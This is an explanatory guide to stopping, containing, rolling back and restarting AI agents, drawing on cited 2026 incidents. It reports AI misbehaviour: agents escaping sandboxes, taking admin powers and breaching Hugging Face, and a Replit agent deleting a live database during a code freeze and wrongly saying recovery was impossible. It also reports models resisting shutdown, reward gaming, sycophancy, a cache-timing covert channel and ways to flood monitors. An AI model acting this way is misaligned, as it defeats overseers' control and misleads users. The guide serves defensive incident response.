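### Automatic limits in financial markets

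Trading firms faced the problem of fast software before AI developers did. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. Knight lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes, roughly $9 million a minute. At that rate, it would have lost about $270 million during a 30-minute investigation.

The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have automated controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits before they reach the market. It was already in force when Knight's software failed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later fined the firm for violating it. EU rules on algorithmic trading also require a "kill functionality" that lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders immediately in an emergency.

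A preset limit acts before the harm, without anyone having to decide whether the software is malfunctioning. It blocks an order for too much money whether a bug, a thief or an overconfident trader placed it. The kill function is for whatever the limits let through, but it can't reverse completed trades.

A company can copy the first rule wherever a system can count the harm an agent does through it. For example, its payment system could refuse refunds beyond $2,000 an hour until a person raises the limit. The faulty agent that pays out $50 every ten seconds would reach that limit after 40 refunds, in less than seven minutes, and the system would block further refunds even if nobody was awake and the monitor had missed the fault. Such a limit is a better first investment than a clever monitor because it is simple to test and hard for the agent to get around by arguing.

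Limits like those on stock orders don't work for everything. A stock order has a price, but there is no obvious way to measure the harm from an agent that reads confidential files, and reading ten files may do more harm than reading 10,000. Orders also pass through a broker on their way to an exchange, while an agent may reach the outside world through email, code, payments and other agents, each of which needs its own limit.

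### Needless stops and provoked stops

Automatic stops can cause a new kind of outage, and companies need to know how often this happens. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* says that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room terminates jobs or how many false alerts led to interventions. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether its triggers are well chosen or researchers are losing work every day.

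The damage from needless stops also builds up. A team that loses three nights of work to false alarms may ask for an exemption, or move its agent to a system that the monitor doesn't cover. The cost *C* should include this loss of cooperation, because counting only lost computing time understates the harm from an indiscriminate trigger.

An attacker can set off false alarms on purpose, either to cause an outage or to hide a real attack among them. If someone sent the company's agents 90 messages a day that made harmless sessions look suspicious, the example's monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every 0.9 real ones. The share of alarms that are real would fall from 8% to 0.9%. That is below even the lower threshold, so a company that followed the formula would stop responding to this trigger, as the attacker wants.

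The best protection against fake alarms is a trigger that outsiders can't easily set off. A customer can write an email that sounds like a hostile instruction, but cannot normally make the database record the use of a key that the agent doesn't have. The company can also keep each automatic stop small, so that a fake alarm interrupts one session instead of the whole service. If the number of stops suddenly jumps, the system should page a person and keep stopping the affected sessions in the meantime, because switching the automatic stop off would give the attacker a way to disable it.

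### When staff ignore alarms

Staff can reach the same result without an attacker. At the original rates, the engineer sees about 11 false alarms for every real one. The chance that any given ten alarms in a row are all false is 42%, and after such a run she may have learned to dismiss them without looking. If she and her colleagues ignore half of the alarms at random, the monitor's effective detection rate drops from 90% to 45%.

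OpenAI tries to avoid this by filtering alarms before people see them. For much of the activity it monitors, the first layer checks for patterns in a model's internal activity and is designed to miss less, even if that means more false alarms. A second model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI also automatically checks the transcript against network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

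If a second check in the example dismissed 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly dismissed 5% of the real ones, the engineer would get about two alarms a day instead of 11, and 46% of them would be real. The second check would miss a few real incidents and delay the alarms, giving a fast agent more time to act. OpenAI partly guards against mistakes in the first layer by sending a random 5% of the activity that layer clears to the next one.

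Filtering is most useful for alarms that need a person's judgement. When the trigger is clear, such as a stolen key, and only one agent would be stopped, the company can suspend that agent automatically and let the engineer investigate in the morning.

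## Containing an AI system in stages

Suspending an agent can mean anything from closing one session to withdrawing the model behind it from every customer. An engineer who knows what each kind of stop leaves running can choose the narrowest one that will work, and won't assume that an agent is contained because its console has stopped showing output.

### Nine actions, from narrow to broad

| Action | What stops | What continues | What else may break | How to confirm it |
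|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the rate | Actions above the limit | Harmful actions, more slowly | Legitimate work at busy times | Count the actions that reach the database or payment system |
| Disable one tool | New actions through that tool | Other routes to the same data | Tasks that need the tool | Make a harmless test call, which should fail |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | New access with those credentials | Requests that other systems have already accepted | Programs that share the credentials | Try an old token on every system it opened |
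| End a session | That run of the agent | Other copies, and scripts the agent has started | Half-finished tasks | Wait past the next scheduled start and look for new activity |
| Block access to the model | New decisions by the agent | Commands already under way | Other agents on the same connection | Send a test request and look for the refusal in the model server's log |
| Isolate the network | Traffic to and from the machine | Programs on the machine | Monitoring and remote repair | Try to connect from inside, including through DNS |
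| Stop a model for all users | Its output across the provider's service | Copies that run elsewhere | Every product built on the model | Query it in each region and on each platform |
| Halt training | Further changes to the model | Saved versions, evaluations and products | Research schedules | Check that the chips are idle and no new versions appear |
| Quarantine the weights | New copies and new runs from that store | Earlier copies, and models already loaded | Research that needs the weights | Try to load them from an ordinary account |

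The order is approximate, and responders don't have to work through it from the top. A company that rents its model can usually take only the first six actions, because the provider controls the rest.

Rate limits suit agents that people can't do without. If the agent that alters a record every two seconds is limited to one change a minute, it alters 60 records in an hour instead of 1,800, and the engineer has more time to investigate. A rate limit doesn't help when a single action does all the harm.

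To revoke an agent's credentials, the company needs a complete list of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's potential "blast radius", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. An OAuth grant lets one application act inside another on a user's behalf, and an SSH key opens a remote machine. Changing the agent's password may leave all four valid. Some systems check only the signature and expiry time of a token, a temporary digital pass, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires.

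An order to halt training should specify which work it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after the pause, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so halting training alone would not have stopped them. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI defined a pause in September by what the models could do, and suspended certain work in which its most capable models use tools.

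Quarantining the weights means locking them so nobody can copy or run them. It does not affect copies that already exist. OpenAI found another copy of its research model on 29 July, six days after its staff reported the shutdown complete. It has since said it is tightening access to model weights. Responders should lock the weights rather than delete them, because investigators may need to run the model again to find out why it misbehaved.

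### A payment the agent has already sent

Suppose the company also uses an agent to pay suppliers. At three in the morning, the agent instructs the payment system to send $48,000 to an account that doesn't belong to any known supplier. The engineer ends the agent's process, and her console shows it as stopped.

The payment can still go out because the instruction is now a record in the payment system, which will pass it to the bank whether or not the agent is running. The agent may also have saved its token in a file or given it to a subagent, and anyone who holds a copy can send more instructions. The company's scheduler, which starts programs on a timetable and restarts those that crash, may also treat the ended process as a crash and launch the agent again. The new copy could find the task unfinished and pay the $48,000 a second time. A payment system can prevent that by refusing a second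 instruction with the same reference number.

The engineer therefore has several routes to close, and the order matters. Let *h* be the expected loss per minute while a route stays open, and *t* the minutes she needs to close it. If she closes route A and then route B, the company loses:

*h*ᴀ*t*ᴀ + *h*ʙ(*t*ᴀ + *t*ʙ)

In the opposite order, it loses *h*ʙ*t*ʙ + *h*ᴀ(*t*ᴀ + *t*ʙ). Starting with A reduces the loss when *h*ᴀ/*t*ᴀ > *h*ʙ/*t*ʙ, so she should begin with the route that loses the most per minute for each minute of work.

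Suppose the payment system will send its queue to the bank at some point in the next half-hour, with every moment equally likely. Each minute before the waiting payment is held then adds $1,600 to the expected loss, and she needs two minutes to find and hold it. Meanwhile, the agent is sending other wrong payments worth $1,000 a minute, and blocking its account in the payment system takes one minute. The ratios are 800 for the hold and 1,000 for the block, so she blocks first, and the expected loss is $5,800. Holding the payment first would raise it to $6,200. If she spent five minutes copying the agent's memory before blocking the account and then holding the payment, the expected loss would be $18,800.

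Nobody can estimate these figures well at three in the morning, so the company should work out the order in advance. For this agent, it could be:

1. Block new instructions from the agent's account in the payment system. This covers the running agent, the copied token and any restarted copy.
2. Hold the waiting payment or, if it has gone, ask the bank to recall it.
3. Switch off the agent's entry in the scheduler, which might otherwise replace a paused agent as if it had crashed.
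4. Pause the agent's process without ending it.
5. Revoke its tokens and its permission to obtain new ones, since they may also open email or customer records.
6. Copy its memory, files and logs.
7. End the process.

The engineer can't do all of this under the delegation described earlier. She may suspend an agent and revoke its tokens, but only the incident commander may cut off access to payments, and nobody is authorised to hold a payment. A company whose agents pay people should have someone from finance on call who is authorised to hold payments. If that person holds the payment while the commander blocks the account, the expected loss falls to $4,200.

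She should confirm the result in the payment system, because her console only shows that one process has ended. The payment system should reject the old token, and its log should show no new instructions from the agent after the scheduler's next start time has passed.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, was written mainly for AI developers. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The guidance's examples include unauthorised financial transactions, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If a hostile invoice had tricked the agent into paying, however, the payment would fall outside the agencies' definition, because they would treat it as instructed. The engineer can't know at the start whether the agent was tricked,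 but the steps are the same either way.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the guidance's list of what to monitor. The list covers the model, the software around it, the machine and the network, but omits the identities and tokens through which a deployed agent acts. Mitiga sells security services, but the payment example supports the criticism, because someone using the copied token from another computer might leave no trace on the agent's machine or network.

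### Saving evidence before a stop

Ending a process erases its working memory, which may hold the text the agent has just read, the tokens it was using and commands it had not yet sent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies' guidance recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. This often means machines that the system deletes after each job, which makes losing that memory more likely. The guidance also tells operators to preserve model weights and the environments in which agents ran, to the extent that an investigation needs them. To do both, a company needs a way to suspend automatic deletion as soon as an incident begins.

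NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection immediately before shutdown, but both belong to the same response stage, and a responder can't tell from the numbering which to do first. Pausing the process usually avoids the choice, because a paused agent can't act and its memory stays intact. Disconnecting the machine from the network also preserves the memory, but it's less effective because the agent can still change or delete files on that machine.

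If neither is possible, the engineer has to weigh the evidence against the harm. If an agent is losing $1,000 a minute, taking five minutes to copy its memory costs $5,000. That might be worth it if investigators couldn't otherwise learn where a stolen token went. Once the payment system has blocked the agent, the same copy costs almost nothing. If the agent is deleting patient records or attacking another company, she should shut it down immediately and accept the loss of evidence. The same applies if the agent is destroying its own logs, since waiting wouldn't save them.

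A company can reduce that loss by continuously copying logs to a place the agent can't reach. The systems that receive the agent's requests also keep their own records, and the author from Mitiga recommends treating the agent's account of itself as a claim rather than evidence. Companies should keep those records for months. According to TechRadar, a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, so a log kept for only 30 days would have been deleted before anyone discovered the tip.

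### Cutting the link to the model

An agent's software repeatedly sends the model a description of the situation, receives the next step in reply, and carries it out. The model often runs on different machines from the software, and these may belong to another company. If a responder cuts the connection between the software and the model, the software receives no further steps.

The NCSC's advice of 20 August 2026 says organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity immediately and, where necessary, restrict both the agent's network access and its communications with the infrastructure that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the agency also recommends keeping agents, their supporting systems and the model servers separate where possible. This separation makes the link between an agent and its model easier to cut. The NCSC plans to replace this interim advice with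 formal guidance.

CIR Magazine's *NCSC* describes the same capability as being able to "pull the plug", and links the advice to a government-backed safety assessment in July. In ten evaluation runs, researchers on that assessment found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. The worst was a failed attempt to tamper with an open-source software project.

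Cutting only the model link doesn't stop scripts the agent has already started, and some agent software switches to a backup model when the usual one doesn't respond. Cutting only the network may not stop the agent either if the model runs on the same machine. A company should therefore be able to cut both. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model following instructions.

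OpenAI's Control Room, announced on 9 November, can cut off one research job at a time from the company's models. Before producing any output, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job may continue. Once a job is stopped, every engine refuses it, whichever model it requests. Raj says OpenAI put the check there because research job code is decentralised and changes often, while far fewer pieces of code run the models. Someone could still start an engine without the check, so OpenAI continually searches for such engines, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

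### What the 35 seconds leave out

The delay is at most 35 seconds. It happens because the system stores permissions for a short time to cope with the volume of requests, so a stopped job can continue until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

The figure excludes everything that happens before the order arrives, including any delay between making a decision and entering it. In OpenAI's announcement, the count starts from "a decision to intervene", but in the fuller definition that NDTV quotes, it starts when Control Room receives the instruction.

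The time before the order can be much longer than thirty-five seconds. When a model in training reached an outside chatbot in September, a person was reviewing the alert within 18 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and OpenAI acknowledged "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

The figure also describes only model output. CIOL points out that the research job may keep running after it loses access to the model. A program the agent wrote could keep copying files, and a message it sent would already have gone out. In the payment example, Control Room could stop the agent from composing a second instruction but couldn't recall the first.

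Control Room doesn't cover the models in OpenAI's products, and Diario TI notes that OpenAI gives no times for withdrawing them. It also notes that nobody independent has validated the 35-second figure. When OpenAI announced Control Room, the rule that blocks all output if the service fails covered every research job using frontier models. OpenAI was still extending the rule to other research jobs.

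### Who controls each switch

Someone else may control the switch the engineer needs. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts the possible stops by level, from chips and data centres to networks and software. Every level has one or more "intervention owners", the people or organisations with the technical control to carry out a stop, whether or not they developed or own the AI. In July, OpenAI ran the agents, but Hugging Face locked out the last of them without knowing whose they were.

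Each level also offers both narrow and broad stops. At the network level, an owner can block a single internet address or disconnect many. At the infrastructure level, they can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. The level is therefore a poor predictor of how disruptive a stop will be, and disconnecting one chip may affect fewer people than withdrawing a popular model through software.

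Feldgoise and colleagues match the stop to the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block the person's internet address or account. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, responders may need several broader stops at once, whose owners have to coordinate. Before ordering a stop, someone should establish where the incident originates, which stop will end it with the least disruption, who controls that stop and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. If a company adds a telephone number to each row of its list of actions in advance, responders will already know who controls each stop and how to reach them.

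Looking for the least disruptive stop takes time, and the first choice may fail. Suppose a narrow stop costs *n*, works with probability *q*, and takes *t* minutes to try and check. A broad stop costs *b* and always works. If harm continues at *r* dollars a minute whenever the narrow stop fails, trying it first has an expected cost of *n* + (1 − *q*)(*rt* + *b*). That is less than *b* when:

*n* + (1 − *q*)*rt* < *qb*

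If a narrow stop costs $500, works 80% of the time and needs five minutes, and a broad stop costs $50,000, the narrow stop is the better first move as long as the harm is below $39,500 a minute. The payment agent's harm is far below that. Knight Capital lost millions of dollars a minute and would have done better to stop everything at once.

A broad stop is harder to justify if it could injure someone. A hospital can't safely disconnect a data centre to contain a billing agent if the data centre also runs its patient monitors. It should separate the agent from the monitors beforehand, so that it can stop the agent alone.

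### The objection that shutdown comes too late

Critics of kill switches argue that an emergency stop comes after the damage is done, so companies should focus on limiting what agents can do. An executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot makes a version of this case in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*. He argues that large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and services, so shutting them all down to stop one would do more damage than the incident. He adds that no shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, which he attributes to poor configuration and monitoring.

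The payment example partly supports him. If the payment system had blocked any payment above $5,000 to an unfamiliar account, the $48,000 would not have entered the queue. A stop, by contrast, usually depends on monitoring, which is expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

However, limits work only if the agent can't get around them. In June and July, OpenAI's agents acquired administrator powers that nobody had given them, and the American guidance tells developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Limits also do little to prevent harm that an agent causes while acting within its legitimate permissions. The agent that overwrote customer records at three in the morning was allowed to edit them, and a company can't remove that permission without giving up the agent's work.

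A late stop can still prevent most of the harm when an incident lasts for hours or days. OpenAI's agents first took secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July, ran their own commands on its systems eleven and a half hours later, and were still active there on 13 July. Stopping them an hour after the first theft wouldn't have saved those secrets, but it would have come before they ran the commands.

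The ThoughtSpot executive proposes revoking an agent's credentials and its access to particular systems without shutting down the rest of the business. This is still an emergency stop, though a narrow one, and someone must have the authority and the means to carry it out at night. His argument is strong against a company whose only switch turns everything off. Such a company should first limit what its agents can spend, delete and reach, then build narrow stops for harm those limits don't prevent. It still needs the broad switch in case an agent escapes its limits and leaves copies of itself in places nobody has found.

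## Rolling back and restarting

After the engineer stops the agent that overwrote customer records, the company still has thousands of wrong addresses, and nobody is maintaining the database. Last week's version of the agent worked, but bringing it back means restoring much more than the model, and the company cannot undo some of the agent's effects.

### What the previous version includes

| Part | What it is | What may happen if the company doesn't restore it |
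|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | The model keeps any bad habits from its latest training |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives with every task | A bad instruction misleads the older model too |
| Safety filters | Programs that block certain inputs and outputs | A loosened filter lets the same harm through |
| Tool permissions | What the agent can do in other systems | The agent can still edit records it should only read |
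| Retrieval data | Documents the agent looks up as it works | The agent finds the same false information |
| Agent memory | Notes the agent keeps between tasks | The agent resumes a mistaken plan |
| Changed records | Addresses, files and other data the agent altered | The agent treats its own errors as facts |

Suppose the company installs a new model on Monday, and on Tuesday someone adds an outdated customer list to the agent's retrieval data. The agent treats the list as correct and starts changing addresses in the database to match it. The engineers suspect the new model and restore last week's weights, but the older model finds the same list and overwrites the same addresses. Even deleting the list may not help if the agent has saved a note saying the list is correct.

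Restoring one part can also create a new fault. Suppose Monday's release included a tool that previews each change, and a prompt that relies on it. An older model that handles the tool badly might skip the preview and save changes unchecked. If the six parts other than the records each have an old and a new version, there are 64 (2⁶) possible combinations, and the company has probably run only a few. It should number each working combination as a release and restore the whole release unless it knows which part is at fault.

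Replit, a company whose AI agent builds software for its users, automatically saves checkpoints that combine the project's files and settings, the conversation, the agent's memory and the database, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. In *Replit App History*, written for Replit's database supplier Neon, Soto (2025) explains that older code may not work if the structure of the database has since changed. The same problem affects any software that stores data.

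### A rollback, step by step

The company first has to choose a known good state, which may be older than the last version before the complaints. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had learned to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned one. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour. It also changed the training tasks, because the model could otherwise have relearned the same habits.

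The next step is to check that the chosen version is still safe to run. Restoring last week's permission list, for instance, may give the agent back the access that responders removed during containment. An older version may also have weaknesses that a later one fixed, a risk that He and Yu mention in their example of an agent that proposes rolling back a deployment.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, the newer model Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If a provider fell back from Astra to Sol, 41% of such requests would get past the model instead of 8.5%, almost five times as many. Sol is less skilled at hacking, so its answers would be less dangerous, and separate filters might catch some of them. The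 provider could also block a wider range of hacking requests until Astra returned.

Time can pass between approving a rollback and carrying it out. In He and Yu's design, the broker compares the live system with the evidence behind the approval just before it acts, and does not proceed if the two differ too much.

The company can then send a small share of the work to the restored version and watch for the fault. If the fault occurs in a fraction *f* of sessions, the chance of missing it in *n* sessions is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3/*f* sessions, which is about 150 sessions for a fault that occurs in one session out of 50 and about 3,000 for one that occurs in one out of 1,000. A company with 10,000 sessions a day that sends 5% of them to the restored version would need six days to test for the rarer fault at that level. If its monitor recognises the fault only half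 the time, it would need twelve days.

Meanwhile, human staff or a simple fallback should handle the other 95% of the work. If the faulty version keeps handling it, a slow and careful switch prolongs the harm.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced this trade-off in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of the company's two accounts.

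OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the rollback of a model update. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. If they moved users across at an even rate, which OpenAI doesn't say, the average user still had the faulty model for about 12 hours after the rollback began.

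Changing the prompt first was sensible because it took effect much faster than replacing the model. But instructions that restrain a flattering model could make a more balanced one too blunt, so a company should remove them when it restores the older model. OpenAI doesn't say whether it removed its own.

Neither account names the person or role that decided to launch the update, change the prompt or roll back, but the longer one explains why OpenAI launched the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the update. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy. The company relied on the favourable results and later called this the wrong decision.

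In the shorter account, published a few days earlier, OpenAI leaves out the testers' doubts and blames too much attention to short-term feedback. In the longer one, it suspects several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If that is right, removing the ratings-based reward alone might not have fixed the model, which is a good reason to restore a whole earlier version when the cause is uncertain.

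The rollback couldn't take back advice users had already followed. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's saved memories about a user sometimes make sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account mentions checking the memories saved while the faulty model was running.

OpenAI then changed how it approves launches. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Under these rules, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April launch. But OpenAI doesn't say how strong such doubts must be or who weighs them against good numbers.

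### Recovering data that an agent damaged

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent still deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work.

He got the data back anyway. Fortune describes a manual recovery, while SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. In both accounts the agent was wrong that the data was unrecoverable, and a more trusting user might have given up. Responders should test a recovery themselves rather than ask the agent that did the damage. Soto had described a way to do this two months earlier. Replit can open a temporary copy of an app and its database from a chosen moment, typically up to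 seven days back, without touching the live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr judged that the separation would have prevented the deletion. That makes separation better protection than any backup, but it doesn't suit the agent in the running example, whose job is to edit live customer records.

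By default, Replit's rollback leaves the database unchanged. A user can choose to include the development database, but must restore the live one separately. Someone who rolls back in a hurry after a deletion could therefore recover the code and still have an empty database. Restoring a scheduled backup replaces all the current data, and Replit warns that users need its support team to get the newer data back.

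Restoring everything often removes legitimate changes along with the agent's. Suppose the agent altered 1,800 records in an hour, during which customers made 300 genuine changes. Restoring the whole database would erase both. Instead, the company can open the older copy alongside the live one, use the log to find the 1,800 records and copy back their old values. It should skip any record that a customer has corrected since. This requires a log that separates the agent's changes from everyone else's, and backups that the agent can't delete. Jarmak recommends keeping the whole recovery path inaccessible to the agent.

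### Actions that need compensation

Povey's compensating actions return data to a valid state. Outside the company's own systems, compensation can only reduce the damage:

| What the agent did | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paid the wrong account | Ask the bank to recall the payment | The recipient may have spent the money |
| Sent a customer false information | Send a correction | The customer may have acted on it |
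| Changed an address before a delivery | Send a second parcel | A stranger has the first one |
| Revealed a password | Replace it | Someone may already have used it |

A rollback can repeat the harm. Suppose the payment agent has sent $48,000 to pay an invoice, and the company then restores its payment records to a time before the payment. The restored records show the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The payment system will catch the duplicate only if the payment's reference number comes from the invoice rather than the agent's session.

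To handle this, Jarmak describes having the agent's software log what it intends to do, under a permanent identifier, before it acts on an outside system. If the software crashes before recording the result, its replacement tries again with the same identifier. The outside system must then return the earlier result, reach the same end state without acting twice, or force someone to reconcile the records. The company has to exclude this log from rollbacks, or it will lose the evidence that the payment went out.

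He and Yu require each proposed action to include a rollback plan. For a payment, the plan could only be a recall request that might fail, so the approver would know before approving the payment that the money might not be recovered.

Repairing outside effects can take much longer than restoring a model. By late October 2026, three months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

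### What a restart approver should see

The delegation described earlier leaves restarts to someone who neither ordered the stop nor led the repair. Before approving one, that person should ask for:

- the cause or, if nobody knows it, the reason why the harm can't recur;
- a test that reproduces the original fault and that the repaired system passes;
- the results of deliberate attempts to bring the fault back;
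- proof that the monitor and the stop button work;
- a list of outside effects, with someone responsible for repairing each.

The test usually has to be new, because the faulty version passed the old ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to an internal model after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed, then built new tests from those failures. After its own incidents in 2026, which its pre-release checks had not predicted, Anthropic added a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution, to see whether a model would go out of bounds to solve it.

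Failed test attacks provide only limited reassurance. If agents try 1,000 times to escape and always fail, the true escape rate is probably below about 0.3% per attempt, by the formula above. A training run with a million similar attempts could still produce 3,000 escapes, and a model that is learning may find methods the test agents never tried. The approver should make monitoring a condition of the restart, even when every attack has failed.

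Service can then resume in steps. The customer-records agent might first repeat the incident's tasks on a copy of the database. Next, it could propose changes to live records for a person to approve, then make at most one change a minute on its own, and finally return to normal work. The approver decides beforehand how many clean sessions each step needs. If the original fault appeared in one session out of 50, then 150 clean sessions is reasonable. Anyone with authority to stop the agent can send it back a step without asking the approver.

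### The pauses and restarts of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both resumed work in stages after their agents got into other organisations' systems.

| | OpenAI, July and August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, reported on 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet; some frontier training for two weeks | Training of its most capable models | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones; higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
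| What changed before the restart | Isolation, network controls, monitoring and alignment training | OpenAI fixed flaws that its test agents had found and cut off the internet | A classifier that blocks escape attempts, stronger sandboxes and rules for outside testers |
| What resumed | Approved workloads, then the largest run on 28 August | Training, on 1 October | Cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning |
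| What remained stopped | Some smaller experimental runs | Live internet access during training | Some high-risk training environments |

OpenAI's summer pause began on 20 July, when it shut down the service that ran its training containers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI restored a narrower way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. On 18 August, many Astra and hacking-related workloads were still waiting to meet a tougher security standard, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Reviewing workloads one at a time was a clear improvement on the hurried restart of 7 July.

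According to *Path to Astra*, the condition for restarting the largest run was that "new safety and security requirements were put in place". Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* lists some of the measures, including stronger isolation, continuous security testing and fewer standing privileges. These measures describe work that OpenAI did but don't specify a result that the run had to achieve. The September escape through a misconfigured DNS service happened about three weeks after the restart. OpenAI hasn't said whether the run involved had to meet the August requirements, so the incident doesn't prove that those requirements were too weak.

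The evidence for the October restart was better. OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they also found a way to pass messages by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training 11 days after the pause began.

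OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", in a statement quoted by The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That wording does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that monitors can see. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

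Anthropic's conditions for outside testers are the most specific, and a third party could check most of them. The test environment may connect only to the model, and the tester must check this before every evaluation. The model must first try to escape the environment under close supervision. The tester must also confirm that the task is solvable, state the boundaries in the prompt and use a monitor that stops any run that crosses them.

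The conditions for resuming training are harder to judge. Some environments will resume after a manual review and others after an update to the classifier, but Anthropic does not say what standard either must meet. During a month-long freeze on changes in the spring, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments and reinstated them only after repairs. But it also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use. This suggests that manual review alone is weak evidence that an environment is sound. Anthropic is now tightening its rules for dismissing a warning.

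Most of the training resumed before Anthropic had finished investigating why its models misbehaved. Restarting that early is easier to defend for an evaluation in a sealed sandbox than for training, where a flawed environment can change the model.

Neither company names who approved its restarts. Several of their published conditions would also need a measurable result before anyone could tell whether the company had met them:

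| Published condition | A version that someone could test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's security requirements are "in place" | Each requirement has a named test, a date and a result |
| OpenAI's safeguards "justify broader internet access" | The monitor stops at least 990 of 1,000 staged escapes within a minute |
| Anthropic can "reliably detect and halt" runs that leave their permitted scope | Staged violations trigger a stop at a stated rate and speed |

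The numbers are only illustrations. A company may have good reason to keep some test results private, since details of failures could help an attacker. It could still show those results to an outside reviewer before the restart and publish whether the reviewer agreed that the system had passed.

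## Recording and reviewing each use

Once the agent is running again, the company still has to find out whether the engineer used her authority properly. The reviewer needs a record made during the incident, because the engineer's memory is unreliable. By morning she knows how the incident turned out, and she may sincerely believe she knew it at 3 a.m.

### What the record contains

Suppose the engineer suspends the customer-records agent again, a month after the first incident. Her written trigger is more than fifty changes without a matching customer request. A complete record of that night could look like this:

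| Item | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The engineer's name and the hardware key she used | Sign-in system |
| Time | Alert at 03:04, role active at 03:06, agent suspended at 03:07 | The clock of each system |
| Trigger | 63 changes since 02:00 with no matching request | A saved copy of the database query |
| Reason | "Unexplained changes, same pattern as last month" | The engineer |
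| Permissions granted | Suspend the agent, block new runs, revoke its tokens | Sign-in system |
| Actions | Five commands, including one that the console refused | Agent platform and database |
| Expiry | Role ended at 05:06 | Sign-in system |
| Restoration | Agent restarted at 10:40, with the approver's name | Restart request |

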